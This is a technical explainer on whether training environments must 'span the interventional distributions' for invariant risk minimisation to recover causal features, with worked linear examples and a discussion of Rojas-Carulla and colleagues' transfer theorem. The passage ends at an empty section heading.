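# Must training environments span the interventional distributions for invariant risk minimisation to recover causal features?

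## What does invariant risk minimisation try to learn, and from what data?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a predictor on data from several sources so that it relies only on features whose relation to the target is the same in every source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to make predictors accurate on sources absent from training. The method rests on the idea that the features with a constant relation to the target should be its direct causes. Writers on IRM usually add that the training sources must be diverse enough for this to work. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the condition as environments that "span the do-distribution", and concludes that any IRM solution then recovers the causal features.

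Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the data and picks the predictor with the lowest average error. This criterion does not distinguish a feature that will keep predicting the target from one that happens to predict it in the data at hand. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a classifier of cows and camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green images as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label can change.

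Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, the doctoral thesis that extends the paper, points out that a cow's shape goes with the label every time and green ground only about 90% of the time, so with unlimited data ERM would learn to use the shape. It relies on the background instead because data are finite and the network is large. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, similarly explains that the network learns the background rule for the majority of pictures and memorises the exceptions. ERM can also fail because the spurious feature is the better predictor in training, in which case no amount of extra data helps. The worked example below is of this second kind.

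IRM starts by keeping data from different sources separate. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another. The link between cow and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, and that variation is evidence against relying on it. Pooling the pictures discards that evidence. Real datasets have been pooled in this way. The NIST handwritten digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of the popular MNIST version shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers.

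An environment is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs X and target Y. Environments may differ in place, time or equipment, or because of a deliberate experiment. Splitting a single dataset does not reliably produce useful environments. Two random halves have the same distribution, so comparing them provides no information, and splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations or destroy the invariance that IRM is meant to find. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM in text classification, deliberately builds environments that differ in the strength of their spurious correlations.

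### Interventions and causal parents

A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. The direct causes in the equation for Y are its causal parents. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, for example by fixing a variable at a value, written do(X = x). In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) also count gentler changes as interventions, such as rescaling or shifting a variable's noise. The distribution of all the variables after an intervention is called an interventional distribution, or do-distribution, so each intervention yields an environment.

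Causes are stable under interventions because intervening on an input changes what goes into Y's equation but not the equation itself, so the distribution of Y given its causal parents stays the same. An effect's relation to Y can vary because it depends on the effect's own equation, which an intervention may change. This assumes that no environment intervenes on Y itself. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) calls this assumption modularity and applies it strictly, requiring both the function that produces Y and the distribution of Y's noise to be the same in every environment.

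In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) define an invariant set as a set of input variables given which the distribution of Y is the same in all the environments considered. They call an environment a task. Under modularity, the causal parents of Y form an invariant set, but there may be others.

Arjovsky and colleagues loosen the assumption. They call an intervention valid if the causal graph stays free of loops, the average of Y given its parents does not change, and the variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range. The noise in Y may therefore grow or shrink between environments. They allow this because noise levels vary in real problems and, they argue, a change in noise level does not change the best prediction rule.

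### An example with three variables

Their running example has one cause and one effect, X₁ → Y → X₂. Writing N(0, v) for Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance v, the equations are:

> X₁ ← N(0, σ²)
>
> Y ← X₁ + N(0, σ²)
>
> X₂ ← Y + N(0, 1)

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A least-squares regression of Y on X₁ alone gives the coefficient 1 whatever σ² is. A regression on both inputs gives 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂. X₁ differs from Y by noise of variance σ², and X₂ differs from Y by noise of variance 1, so the regression puts more weight on X₂ as σ² grows.

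| Inputs used | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared error, σ² = 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

ERM relies mostly on X₂ because this lowers the average training error. On the two environments pooled in equal shares, least squares gives weights of 1/16 to X₁ and 15/16 to X₂, with an average error of 0.94, against 15 for the predictor Ŷ = X₁. If a new environment sets X₂ to 10⁶, the pooled predictor is off by roughly 940,000, while the error of Ŷ = X₁ does not change. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore judge a predictor by its largest error over all valid environments. By that measure, Ŷ = X₁ is the only linear predictor with a finite score.

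In the example, the variance of Y given X₁ is σ², which differs between the two environments. {X₁} is therefore not an invariant set in the strict sense of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, and neither are the other three subsets of the inputs. The average of Y given X₁ does stay constant. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, tests whether whole distributions of residuals match across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call such matching unsuited to this example because the variance changes.

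Arjovsky's thesis has a variant in which Y's equation stays the same across environments. All the noise variances are 1, and the environments differ only in the coefficient β of the effect's equation, X₂ ← βY + noise. The training environments have β = 10 and β = 20. {X₁} is an invariant set in the strict sense, and so is the empty set, because nothing upstream of Y changes. In a test environment with β = −200, the pooled least-squares predictor has a mean squared error of about 277, compared with 1 for Ŷ = X₁.

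### The objective and its practical version

IRM splits the predictor into two parts: a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a final predictor w on top of it. With Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is:

> minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
>
> such that, for every training environment e, no other final predictor on top of Φ has a lower loss Rᵉ than w.

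The sum is the ERM part, which is needed because a predictor can be invariant and still predict badly. In the running example, a predictor that ignores both inputs and always outputs 0 is invariant, since 0 is the best constant prediction in both environments, but its errors are 20 and 40.

The new part is the constraint that one w must be optimal in every environment. Under squared error, the best final predictor outputs the average of Y given the features, so one w can be optimal everywhere only if those averages agree between environments for every feature value that occurs in both. For classification with the cross-entropy loss and unrestricted w, Lopez-Paz writes the constraint as conditional independence, meaning that once Φ(X) is known, the environment an example came from adds no information about Y. This is the strict notion of invariance again, now applied to learned features. Learned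 features are the main practical attraction of IRM, since no one would expect a fixed subset of pixels to be the cause of Y.

The problem is hard to solve as it stands, because every constraint contains a minimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a version they call IRMv1. Any rescaling of Φ can be undone by w, so they fix w at the number 1, let Φ output the prediction itself, and penalise the slope of each environment's loss with respect to w:

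> minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

λ controls how strongly violations of invariance are penalised. For a convex loss, a zero slope in an environment means that no rescaling of the prediction would lower the error there. This is a weaker test than the original constraint, which requires w to do at least as well as every other final predictor.

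In the running example, the pooled least-squares predictor has a slope of +0.59 in the environment with σ² = 10 and −0.59 in the one with σ² = 20. ERM stops there because the slopes sum to zero, but the penalty is positive because it squares them. Only two linear predictors have zero slope in both environments: the constant 0, with an average error of 30, and Ŷ = X₁, with an average error of 15. Of these, Ŷ = X₁ scores better because its error is lower. But λ must exceed about 41 before Ŷ = X₁ also scores better than the pooled predictor.

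Arjovsky and colleagues also tried IRMv1 on images. In their Colored MNIST task, the label depends on whether a handwritten digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The digit's colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in testing. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in testing, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a model trained only on greyscale images. Two training environments were enough in this task, which was built so that only the link between colour and label varies between environments. Lopez-Paz, a co-author of the original paper, now concedes there was limited evidence that IRM is better than ERM.

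### Training environments and all valid environments

IRM applies its constraint to the training environments, but its goal concerns all the environments that valid interventions can produce. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all of these environments if and only if it uses just the causal parents of Y, and if and only if it has the lowest worst-case error. The thesis adds that this equivalence requires every intervention that does not act on Y. With fewer interventions, more predictors count as invariant, and the causal one may be one of many.

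Training data always come from fewer environments. In the running example, if the noise variance in Y's equation is fixed at 10 and two training environments differ only in the variance of X₁, the regression on both inputs gives coefficients of 1/11 on X₁ and 10/11 on X₂ in each environment. A representation that keeps both inputs therefore satisfies the IRM constraint. Its error is 0.91, compared with 10 for X₁ alone, so the IRM solution includes X₂, even though it is an effect of Y. Its predictions are then badly wrong in an environment that sets X₂ to 10⁶. Peters and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where the environments are identical, every subset of the inputs appears invariant if the variables are also jointly Gaussian.

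By contrast, the original pair of environments, σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, leaves the equation for X₂ unchanged, and neither environment is close to do(X₂ = 10⁶). Yet together they rule out every linear predictor that uses X₂, because the change in Y's noise shifts the coefficients. Both designs have two environments, but the result depends on which equations differ between those environments.

The training data cannot show whether the environments differ in the right way. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume that an invariance holds across the training tasks and extends to the test task, and they point out that only the first part can be tested. Lopez-Paz calls the problem "doubly underspecified", since the training data cover only some of the environments and include finitely many examples from each. Some assumptions therefore have to come from outside the data. Arjovsky's thesis requires that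 an invariance exists and that the training environments give sufficient coverage, meaning that they are diverse, numerous enough and consistent with that invariance. Accounts of coverage differ a good deal. The linear theorem in the original paper requires a rank condition on the environments' second moments (the averages of products of inputs), whereas *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* requires the environments to span the do-distribution, and cites Rojas-Carulla and colleagues for this requirement.

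## What could it mean for environments to span the interventional distributions?

The phrase "span the do-distribution" comes from a proposition in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, by the statistician Ernest Fokoué. The proposition assumes a structural causal model and states that, if the environments meet this condition, any solution to the IRM problem gives a sufficient statistic for the causal features (roughly, a representation that keeps all the information in them that matters for Y). Fokoué does not define the spanning condition. The closest thing to a definition is an earlier passage on P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of Y when an intervention sets X to x. Each x has its own such distribution, so it is unclear which one "the do-distribution" means, or in what sense environments could span it.

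Fokoué's argument treats a feature as causal if its relation to Y is the same in every possible environment, and it relies on the spanning condition to extend invariance from the training environments to all possible ones. Fokoué lists the number of environments that IRM needs as an open problem. The paper's four simulations do not settle the matter, because none of them runs IRM. In the two that test prediction in a changed environment, Fokoué builds the causal predictor from the known causal structure.

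The citations do not supply the missing definition. Fokoué cites Rojas-Carulla and colleagues for the spanning condition, but they state no such condition. Three of their remarks come near it:

- They report a result of Peters and colleagues for linear Gaussian models: the causal parents are the only invariant set if the interventions occur in informative places, or if there are enough different ones.
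- They observe that their own search method can exclude only inputs whose distribution shifts between training tasks.
- They mention earlier work by another group in which a conditional distribution in the test task is a linear mixture of those in the training tasks. This sounds most like spanning, but it belongs to a different method.

None of these remarks is about IRM, which appeared a year later.

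Fokoué's one-sentence proof relies on "Theorem 1" of the original IRM paper, but that paper has no Theorem 1. Arjovsky and colleagues number their examples, definitions and theorems in a single sequence, and number 1 is the example with one cause and one effect. The relevant result is Theorem 9, where they prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the data are linear and meet a rank condition. They say they could not formulate a matching condition for nonlinear representations. Fokoué's proposition is not restricted to linear data, so citing Theorem 9 instead would not prove it.

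### Five readings

At least five conditions fit the phrase "span the interventional distributions". In linear algebra, a set of vectors spans a space if every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them. For environments, "span" could apply in this sense to the distributions themselves or to vectors computed from them, or it could loosely mean "cover".

| Reading | Definition |
|---|---|
| Full experimental coverage | For every possible input value x, some training environment has do(X = x). |
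| Intervention on every variable | For each relevant input, some training environments differ in that input's structural equation or noise. |
| Moment rank | Vectors built from the environments' means and second moments span a space of at least a stated dimension. |
| Support coverage | Every input value that can occur in testing can also occur in at least one training environment. |
| Mixture coverage | Every test distribution is a weighted average of the training distributions, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. |

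These conditions are far from equivalent. Full experimental coverage and mixture coverage are the most literal readings of "span", and IRM is unnecessary under both.

### Observing every do(X = x)

Suppose an experimenter sets both inputs of the running example, X₁ → Y → X₂, to every possible pair of values. Y still follows its own equation, so its average is x₁. The experimenter has replaced the equation for X₂, so X₂ no longer responds to Y and carries no information about it. At the settings (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the average of Y is 0, 0, 1 and 1. Least squares on the pooled data gives the causal coefficients, 1 on X₁ and 0 on X₂.

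The same reasoning applies to any structural causal model in which nobody intervenes on Y. Intervening on all the inputs cuts every link from Y to its effects and from hidden common causes to the inputs. The average of Y then depends only on the values of its causal parents, and ERM learns this function if the model is flexible enough and there is enough data. A randomised experiment works for the same reason. IRM's constraint adds nothing here because each environment contains a single input value. If the representation keeps all the inputs, no two environments share a value at which their averages of Y could differ.

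Full coverage is also out of reach in most problems, since thirty binary inputs already have more than a billion combinations of values. Fokoué presents IRM as one of several methods for working out interventional distributions from observational data, but someone with full coverage would already have observed all of these distributions and would not need to work them out.

The argument requires the experimenter to set all the inputs together. Suppose half the data come from setting X₁ alone and half from setting X₂ alone. Let the noise in Y have variance 10, and let the chosen values have mean zero and the inputs' natural variances, 10 and 21. In the first half, X₂ is still an effect of Y and predicts it well. Least squares on the pooled data gives weights of 0.86 to X₁ and 0.27 to X₂, so ERM again uses the spurious feature. If the two halves count as two environments, the only linear predictors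 that satisfy the IRM constraint are Ŷ = X₁ and the constant 0. IRM is useful in this case, but the environments no longer cover every joint setting of the inputs.

### Mixtures of the training distributions

For any fixed predictor, the average error on a mixture of environments is a weighted average of its errors on the individual environments, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Robust training minimises the largest error over the training environments, and its solution therefore also has the lowest worst-case error over all their mixtures. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions, that this solution is a stationary point of a weighted sum of the training errors, so robust training amounts to ERM with some reweighting of the environments.

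In the running example, with training environments σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, every linear predictor does at least as badly in the noisier environment. Robust training therefore puts all the weight on σ² = 20 and returns that environment's regression on both inputs. This predictor has errors of 0.93 and 0.95, so its error on any mixture of the two environments is at most 0.95, whereas the causal predictor Ŷ = X₁ has errors of 10 and 20. IRM would make predictions worse for somebody who expects only mixtures of the training environments, because it discards a feature that remains predictive in all of them.

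*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly recommends minimising the worst observed group's error when deployment resembles a mixture of observed groups, but warns that this gives no protection if the difficult group is absent from training. In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) model the problem as a game in which an adversary presents new test distributions by reweighting the likelihoods of the training groups. ERM, or a version of it with added noise, achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee in this game, both for interpolating between the groups and for extrapolating beyond them. Arjovsky notes in the thesis that ERM is also the optimal principle for average error if training and test environments are random draws from the same population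 of environments, unless one can assume something about that population.

The linear-algebra sense of "span" also allows negative weights, so the span can include distributions that are not mixtures of the training environments. In Colored MNIST, colour and label agree 80% of the time in the first training environment and 90% in the second, so they agree between 80% and 90% of the time in any mixture of the two. The test environment, with 10% agreement, is not such a mixture. But eight times the first distribution minus seven times the second gives 10% agreement, and since the environments differ in nothing else, the result is the test distribution. A predictor with equal losses in the two training environments must therefore have the same loss in the test environment.

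An affine combination is one whose weights sum to 1 but may be negative. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) gives a training objective that ranges from ERM, through robustness to mixtures, to robustness to every affine combination. Robustness to every affine combination requires the derivatives of the loss to match across environments, and the solution then approaches the causal one under certain conditions on how the environments differ.

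The running example shows why those conditions matter. Weights of −8 and 9 on the environments σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 reproduce the second moments of σ² = 100, and other weights reach any other value of σ². The only linear predictor whose loss derivatives match in the two environments is Ŷ = X₂, which uses the effect, ignores the cause and has an error of 1 in both. The causal predictor fails this test because the noise in Y varies between environments, which makes its errors unequal. So even when the environments span a family of distributions in the algebraic sense, a method robust to the whole family may not use causal features.

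### Conditions under which IRM has work to do

Training environments can satisfy intervention on every variable, moment rank and support coverage while the pooled data still favour a spurious feature, so under these readings of "span" IRM has a spurious feature to remove.

Intervention on every variable is the closest to how applied researchers describe the requirement. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* assumes that spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the useful relations stay fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise notes that a spurious feature can pass as invariant if the factors behind it stay the same in all the environments. Intervening on every variable requires much less than observing every do(X = x), since a modest change to an equation may be enough. In the running example, the noise in Y could stay at variance 10 while the noise in X₂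 has variance 1 in one environment and 5 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ and X₂ then gives coefficients of 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/3 and 2/3 in the second. The only linear predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint are then Ŷ = X₁ and the constant 0.

The condition is not necessary, however, because the original pair of environments excludes X₂ even though X₂'s equation is the same in both. Deciding which inputs are "relevant", and so need to vary, also takes some knowledge of the problem. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo as saying that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

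Moment rank is the reading under which "span" has its usual mathematical meaning and still leaves room for methods based on invariance. The rank condition in Theorem 9 is one version. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, give another that is easier to picture. In their linear model, each environment adds a random shift to the inputs, while the equation for Y and the noise distribution stay the same. Hidden common causes may link the inputs to Y, but no environment may intervene on these causes or on Y. One environment has no shift and serves as a reference. With μₑ and Σₑ for the mean and covariance of the shift in environment e, the directions seen in training form the space

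> S = range of Σₑ (Σₑ + μₑμₑᵀ),

where the first Σₑ stands for the sum over training environments. Kostin and colleagues prove that the training data determine the causal coefficients only along directions in S.

Suppose, for example, that there are two inputs, and that when one environment raises the mean of both by 1, the mean of Y rises by 3. The two causal coefficients must then sum to 3, but they could be 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 and 3. All three pairs predict that Y will rise by 6 if both inputs rise by 2. But if the first input rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, they predict changes of 1, −1 and −3. The training environment therefore determines the effect of larger shifts in the same direction, but not the effect of shifts in other directions.

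In this example, what the shifts must span depends on the goal. They must span the whole input space to recover all the causal coefficients, but for robust prediction it is enough that the test shifts lie in S, even if some causal coefficients remain unknown. The number of environments doesn't determine whether the shifts span the whole space, because each pure mean shift adds at most one direction, while a single environment with random shifts in every direction can span all of it.

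Kostin and colleagues also tested the distinction on single-cell gene-expression data. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from three other genes, training on unperturbed cells and on cells in which one of the three was knocked out. When the test cells had the same knockout, methods designed for shifts in directions seen in training did best. As the share of test cells with other knockouts grew, these methods fell further behind a method that allows for shifts in unseen directions.

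Support coverage raises the separate question of whether the data determine the prediction rule in the region where it will be used. Suppose X₁ lies between 0 and 1 in every training environment, and Y equals X₁ there. The rule "Y = X₁" and the rule "Y = X₁ up to 1, and 1 from then on" fit equally well, however many environments there are. At do(X₁ = 2), the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 1. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that without prior knowledge there is no reason to expect a predictor to generalise beyond the combined support of the training environments, and they rely on a simple final predictor, such as a linear one, to extrapolate further. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume linearity partly for the same reason. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) treats support coverage as an optional assumption and studies cases where the test inputs fall outside the training support.

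Support coverage is not enough to identify the causal features. A Gaussian input can take any value, so a single Gaussian environment covers every input, but it gives IRM no variation between environments to use. Two environments can also cover a region by dividing it between them. If one contains only inputs below 0 and the other only inputs above 0, an unrestricted final predictor can use a different rule on each side. A representation that keeps all the inputs then satisfies the IRM constraint, even if some of them are spurious.

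## What did Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove about transfer across interventions?

The main theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues shows that a predictor built on a given invariant set has the lowest possible worst-case error over a very large family of distributions. When the invariant set consists of the causal parents of Y, this family is roughly the set of all interventional distributions that leave Y's equation unchanged. The predictor might be tested on any of these distributions, but the theorem does not require diverse training data. It also does not show how to find the invariant set.

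### The assumptions

The learner has labelled data from one or more training environments and none from the test environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues make three assumptions:

- **A1:** There is a set of inputs given which Y has the same distribution in every training environment.
- **A1′:** Given the same inputs, Y also has that distribution in the test environment.
- **A2:** Y is a linear function of those inputs plus noise, and the noise is independent of them and has the same distribution in every environment.

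Many older methods for transferring a predictor between datasets assume "covariate shift", meaning that the distribution of Y given *all* the inputs stays the same. A1 and A1′ are weaker because they only require the distribution of Y given some subset of the inputs to stay the same.

The learner can test A1 on training data, but not A1′. If two sets are invariant in training and only one stays invariant in testing, no amount of training data will show which. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call A1′ a strong assumption, but they doubt that anybody could prove a nontrivial result in this setting without a similar one. A2 lets the learner extrapolate beyond the training support.

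If every environment results from an intervention on variables other than Y, the causal parents satisfy A1 and A1′, because Y's equation and the distribution of its noise are the same in training and testing. The parents also satisfy A2 if that equation is linear with additive noise. The argument fails if Y and one of its parents have a hidden common cause, because Y's noise is then no longer independent of the parents.

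The running example with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 violates A1 because the noise in Y changes between environments. In the variant from Arjovsky's thesis, only the coefficient β in X₂'s equation changes (10 and 20 in training). This variant satisfies all three assumptions with {X₁} as the invariant set.

### The theorem and its proof

Let U be the variables in the invariant set and V the remaining inputs. The proposed predictor, f\*, is the average of Y given U, so it does not depend on V. The learner can estimate f\* by regressing Y on U in the pooled training data.

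The family 𝒫 contains every joint distribution in which Y given U is distributed as in training. U itself may have any distribution, and V may depend on U and Y in any way. (For technical reasons, all the distributions must have densities with respect to the same product measure.) Theorem 1 states that no linear predictor has a smaller worst-case squared error over 𝒫 than f\*. A version in the appendix drops A2 and covers all continuous predictors. The proof has six steps:

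1. Take any rival predictor f(u, v) and any test distribution Q in 𝒫, with density q.
2. Build a second distribution P with density p(u, v, y) = q(u, y) · q(v). U and Y have the same joint distribution as under Q, and V has the same distribution as before, but V is now independent of both.
3. P is also in 𝒫, because Y given U has not changed.
4. Under P, V carries no information about U or Y. For each fixed value v, the rival is just a function of U, and the function of U with the lowest squared error is the average of Y given U. The rival's error under P is therefore at least that of f\*.
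5. Since f\* ignores V, its error under P equals its error under Q.
6. So for every Q in 𝒫 there is a P in 𝒫 on which the rival does at least as badly as f\* does on Q. The rival's worst-case error cannot be lower than that of f\*.

With a dataset, step 2 means shuffling V among the examples while leaving U and Y in place. In the variant with β = 10 and β = 20, pooled least squares gives X₁ a weight of 0.185 and X₂ a weight of 0.054. The table compares this predictor with Ŷ = X₁ and with the constant 0.

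| Test distribution | Pooled predictor | Ŷ = X₁ | Ŷ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 0.29 | 1 | 2 |
| β = 20 | 0.08 | 1 | 2 |
| β = 10, X₂ shuffled | 2.26 | 1 | 2 |
| β = 20, X₂ shuffled | 4.03 | 1 | 2 |
| β = −200 | 277 | 1 | 2 |

The pooled predictor is much better than Ŷ = X₁ on both training distributions, but worse on their shuffled versions. Since 𝒫 puts no limit on the variance of X₂, any linear predictor with a nonzero weight on X₂ has infinite worst-case error.

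The proof uses only the average of Y given U, so it still works if the noise in Y varies between environments, as Arjovsky and colleagues allow, provided that 𝒫 is redefined as the distributions with the right conditional average and a bounded noise variance. Then Ŷ = X₁ is worst-case optimal in the running example too. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, extend the theorem to every loss for which the mean is the best prediction, which covers binary classification. They also require the worst-case error of f\* to be finite, because otherwise every predictor has an infinite worst-case error and the theorem doesn't distinguish f\* from the rest.

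### The diversity is in the test distributions

The proof depends on the training environments only through f\*. If the invariant set is known, one training environment is enough to estimate f\*. With only one environment, A1 holds trivially for every set of inputs.

The proof requires a varied family of test distributions. If U is the set of causal parents, 𝒫 covers essentially every distribution that interventions sparing Y can produce, since such interventions can give the parents any joint distribution and can make the other inputs depend on the parents and Y in any way. Fixing a continuous input at exactly one value falls outside 𝒫, because the result has no density, but 𝒫 includes arbitrarily narrow distributions around that value. 𝒫 is probably the closest the paper comes to "the do-distribution". *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* instead places its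 spanning condition on the training environments, which Theorem 1 does not support.

Even in testing, the argument here does not need the full family of distributions. One distribution in which the spurious feature is uninformative is enough. Suppose first that β can only lie between 10 and 20 in testing. The pooled predictor then has an error of at most 0.29, so Ŷ = X₁, with an error of 1, is a poor choice. If β can also be 0, X₂ is pure noise in that case, and no predictor can have an error below 1. Ŷ = X₁ is then worst-case optimal, because its error is exactly 1 in every environment.

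Kühne and colleagues turn this observation into a general condition. They call a direct effect of Y "forbidden" if interventions can target it, and everything downstream of it is forbidden too. Every test environment must have a partner environment in which the variables used by the predictor have the same distribution, and in which the forbidden effects add no information about Y once the other inputs are known. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) similarly shows that, in models with hidden common causes, the causal function minimises the worst-case error if all the interventions make the inputs independent of those causes. Where the causal function is not optimal, the paper gives a bound on its distance from better functions that depends on the strength of the hidden confounding.

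Such conditions can fail even when interventions are very strong. In an example from Kühne and colleagues, Y is a fair coin flip with two effects, X₁ and X₂, and interventions can change X₂ in any way. X₁ copies Y exactly if X₂ = 0, and copies it with error probability p if X₂ = 1. Y has no causal parents, so the causal predictor is the constant ½, with a squared error of 0.25. A classifier that uses both inputs has a squared error of at most p(1 − p) in every environment, or 0.09 for p = 0.1. Because no permitted intervention destroys the information X₁ carries about Y, a predictor that ignores X₁ is less accurate without being more robust.

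### The theorem holds for any invariant set

The proof does not require U to contain causes of Y. In the earlier case, the two training environments differ only in the variance of X₁. The regression on both inputs, X₁/11 + 10X₂/11, and the variance of its residuals are the same in each environment, so {X₁, X₂} satisfies A1 and A2. By Theorem 1, this predictor is worst-case optimal over all distributions that preserve the relation between Y and the two inputs. An intervention on X₂ changes that relation, so the theorem does not apply.

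The empty set has the opposite problem of being too cautious. In the variant with β = 10 and β = 20, Y always has mean 0 and variance 2, so the empty set is invariant and Ŷ = 0 is worst-case optimal over all distributions with that Y. In some of these distributions X₁ is unrelated to Y, and Ŷ = X₁ has an error of 3, against 2 for Ŷ = 0. But interventions that do not act on Y cannot break the link from X₁ to Y, so they cannot produce those distributions, and under them Ŷ = 0 has twice the error of Ŷ = X₁. Kühne and colleagues point out that the family of distributions in the theorem depends on the invariant set, and that the theorem does not specify which invariant set to use.

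There are usually several invariant sets. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* proves that, under modularity, the causal parents of Y form an invariant set together with any other variables that are not effects of Y. The set can also include some effects of Y if nobody intervenes on them. Suppose the β example has a third input, X₃, which equals Y plus noise of variance 1 in every training and test environment. Then {X₁, X₃} is invariant and gives an error of 0.5, compared with 1 for {X₁}.

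Kühne and colleagues study a set of this kind, which they call the stable blanket. It consists of the causal parents of Y, the direct effects of Y that are not forbidden, and the other direct causes of those effects. They prove that a predictor based on the stable blanket does at least as well in every environment as one based on the causal parents alone. Anyone who wants robust predictions therefore has good reason to keep X₃, even though it does not cause Y.

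Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, ask the same question about a wider class of predictors, which use the distribution Y would have if somebody intervened on all the inputs whose equations can change. They construct a case in which using all the stable information gives a higher worst-case error than using only some of it. The shuffling argument generally fails for these predictors, because some of them cannot be written as an average of Y given a set of inputs. To learn which equations can change, their method requires every equation that can change in testing to differ between at least two training environments.

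IRM has still more candidates, because it searches over functions of the inputs as well as sets of them. Kühne and colleagues give an example in which Y is standard Gaussian noise, X₁ = δ + Y + noise and X₂ = δ + noise, where the noise terms are independent with unit variance. The environments differ in δ, which shifts both inputs by the same amount. The difference X₁ − X₂ cancels δ, so it meets the IRM constraint however many values of δ occur in training. The predictor (X₁ − X₂)/3 has an error of 2/3, compared with 1 for always predicting 0. If a test environment replaces X₁ with independent noise and leaves X₂ alone, the error rises to 1 + (2 + δ²)/9, or about 2.2 for δ = 3. Both inputs shift between the training environments, but never separately.

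### Average error and the spread of environments

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare the predictors by their average error, a less cautious standard than worst-case error. In their Proposition 2, Y is a linear function of the invariant inputs plus noise of variance σ², and another input, Z, equals γY plus noise. Only the coefficient γ differs between environments, and it is drawn independently for each one from the same distribution, with variance Σ². The invariant predictor has an error of σ² in every environment.

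If γ has mean zero, the pooled predictor's average error across test environments is at least σ². The predictor can learn a positive weight on Z from training environments where γ happens to be positive, but γ is negative about as often as it is positive. If the mean is not zero, the invariant predictor has lower average error than the pooled predictor only when Σ² exceeds a threshold.

The β example shows how high this threshold can be. The invariant predictor's error is 1. With the pooled weights learned from β = 10 and β = 20, the average test error is about 1.67 + 0.0059Σ² if β has mean 0 in testing, so pooling does worse for every Σ². If β has mean 15, the average is about 0.04 + 0.0059Σ², and pooling does better until the standard deviation of β exceeds 12.8, even though the two training values are each only 5 from their mean.

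In Proposition 2, diversity determines whether ignoring a spurious feature is worthwhile. The proposition assumes that the learner already knows the invariant set, so it does not show how much diversity a learner would need to find that set.

### How the subset search works

The invariant set is usually unknown, so Rojas-Carulla and colleagues propose an algorithm to search for it. For each subset of the inputs, the algorithm fits a linear regression on the pooled data and tests whether the residuals on a validation set have the same distribution in every training environment. A test for equal variances is enough if the data are Gaussian; otherwise, they test whether the residuals are independent of the environment label. The algorithm then picks the subset with the lowest validation error among those that pass.

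The subset search resembles the IRM objective, which also minimises training error among candidates that meet an invariance condition. It differs from invariant causal prediction, which returns the intersection of all accepted sets to avoid naming false causes. If all the training environments are identical, every subset is accepted, so invariant causal prediction returns the empty set, whereas the subset search returns all the inputs. Theorem 1 does not address which interventions would leave the causal parents as the only accepted set.

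The significance level of the test controls the trade-off between accuracy and invariance. At a level of zero, the algorithm accepts every subset and reduces to ordinary pooled regression. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use 0.05 in their experiments. Because the number of subsets doubles with each extra input, they also offer a greedy version that adds or removes one input at a time. Another version first narrows the inputs with the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. They give no theoretical guarantee for the greedy version.

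### What the 2018 experiments found

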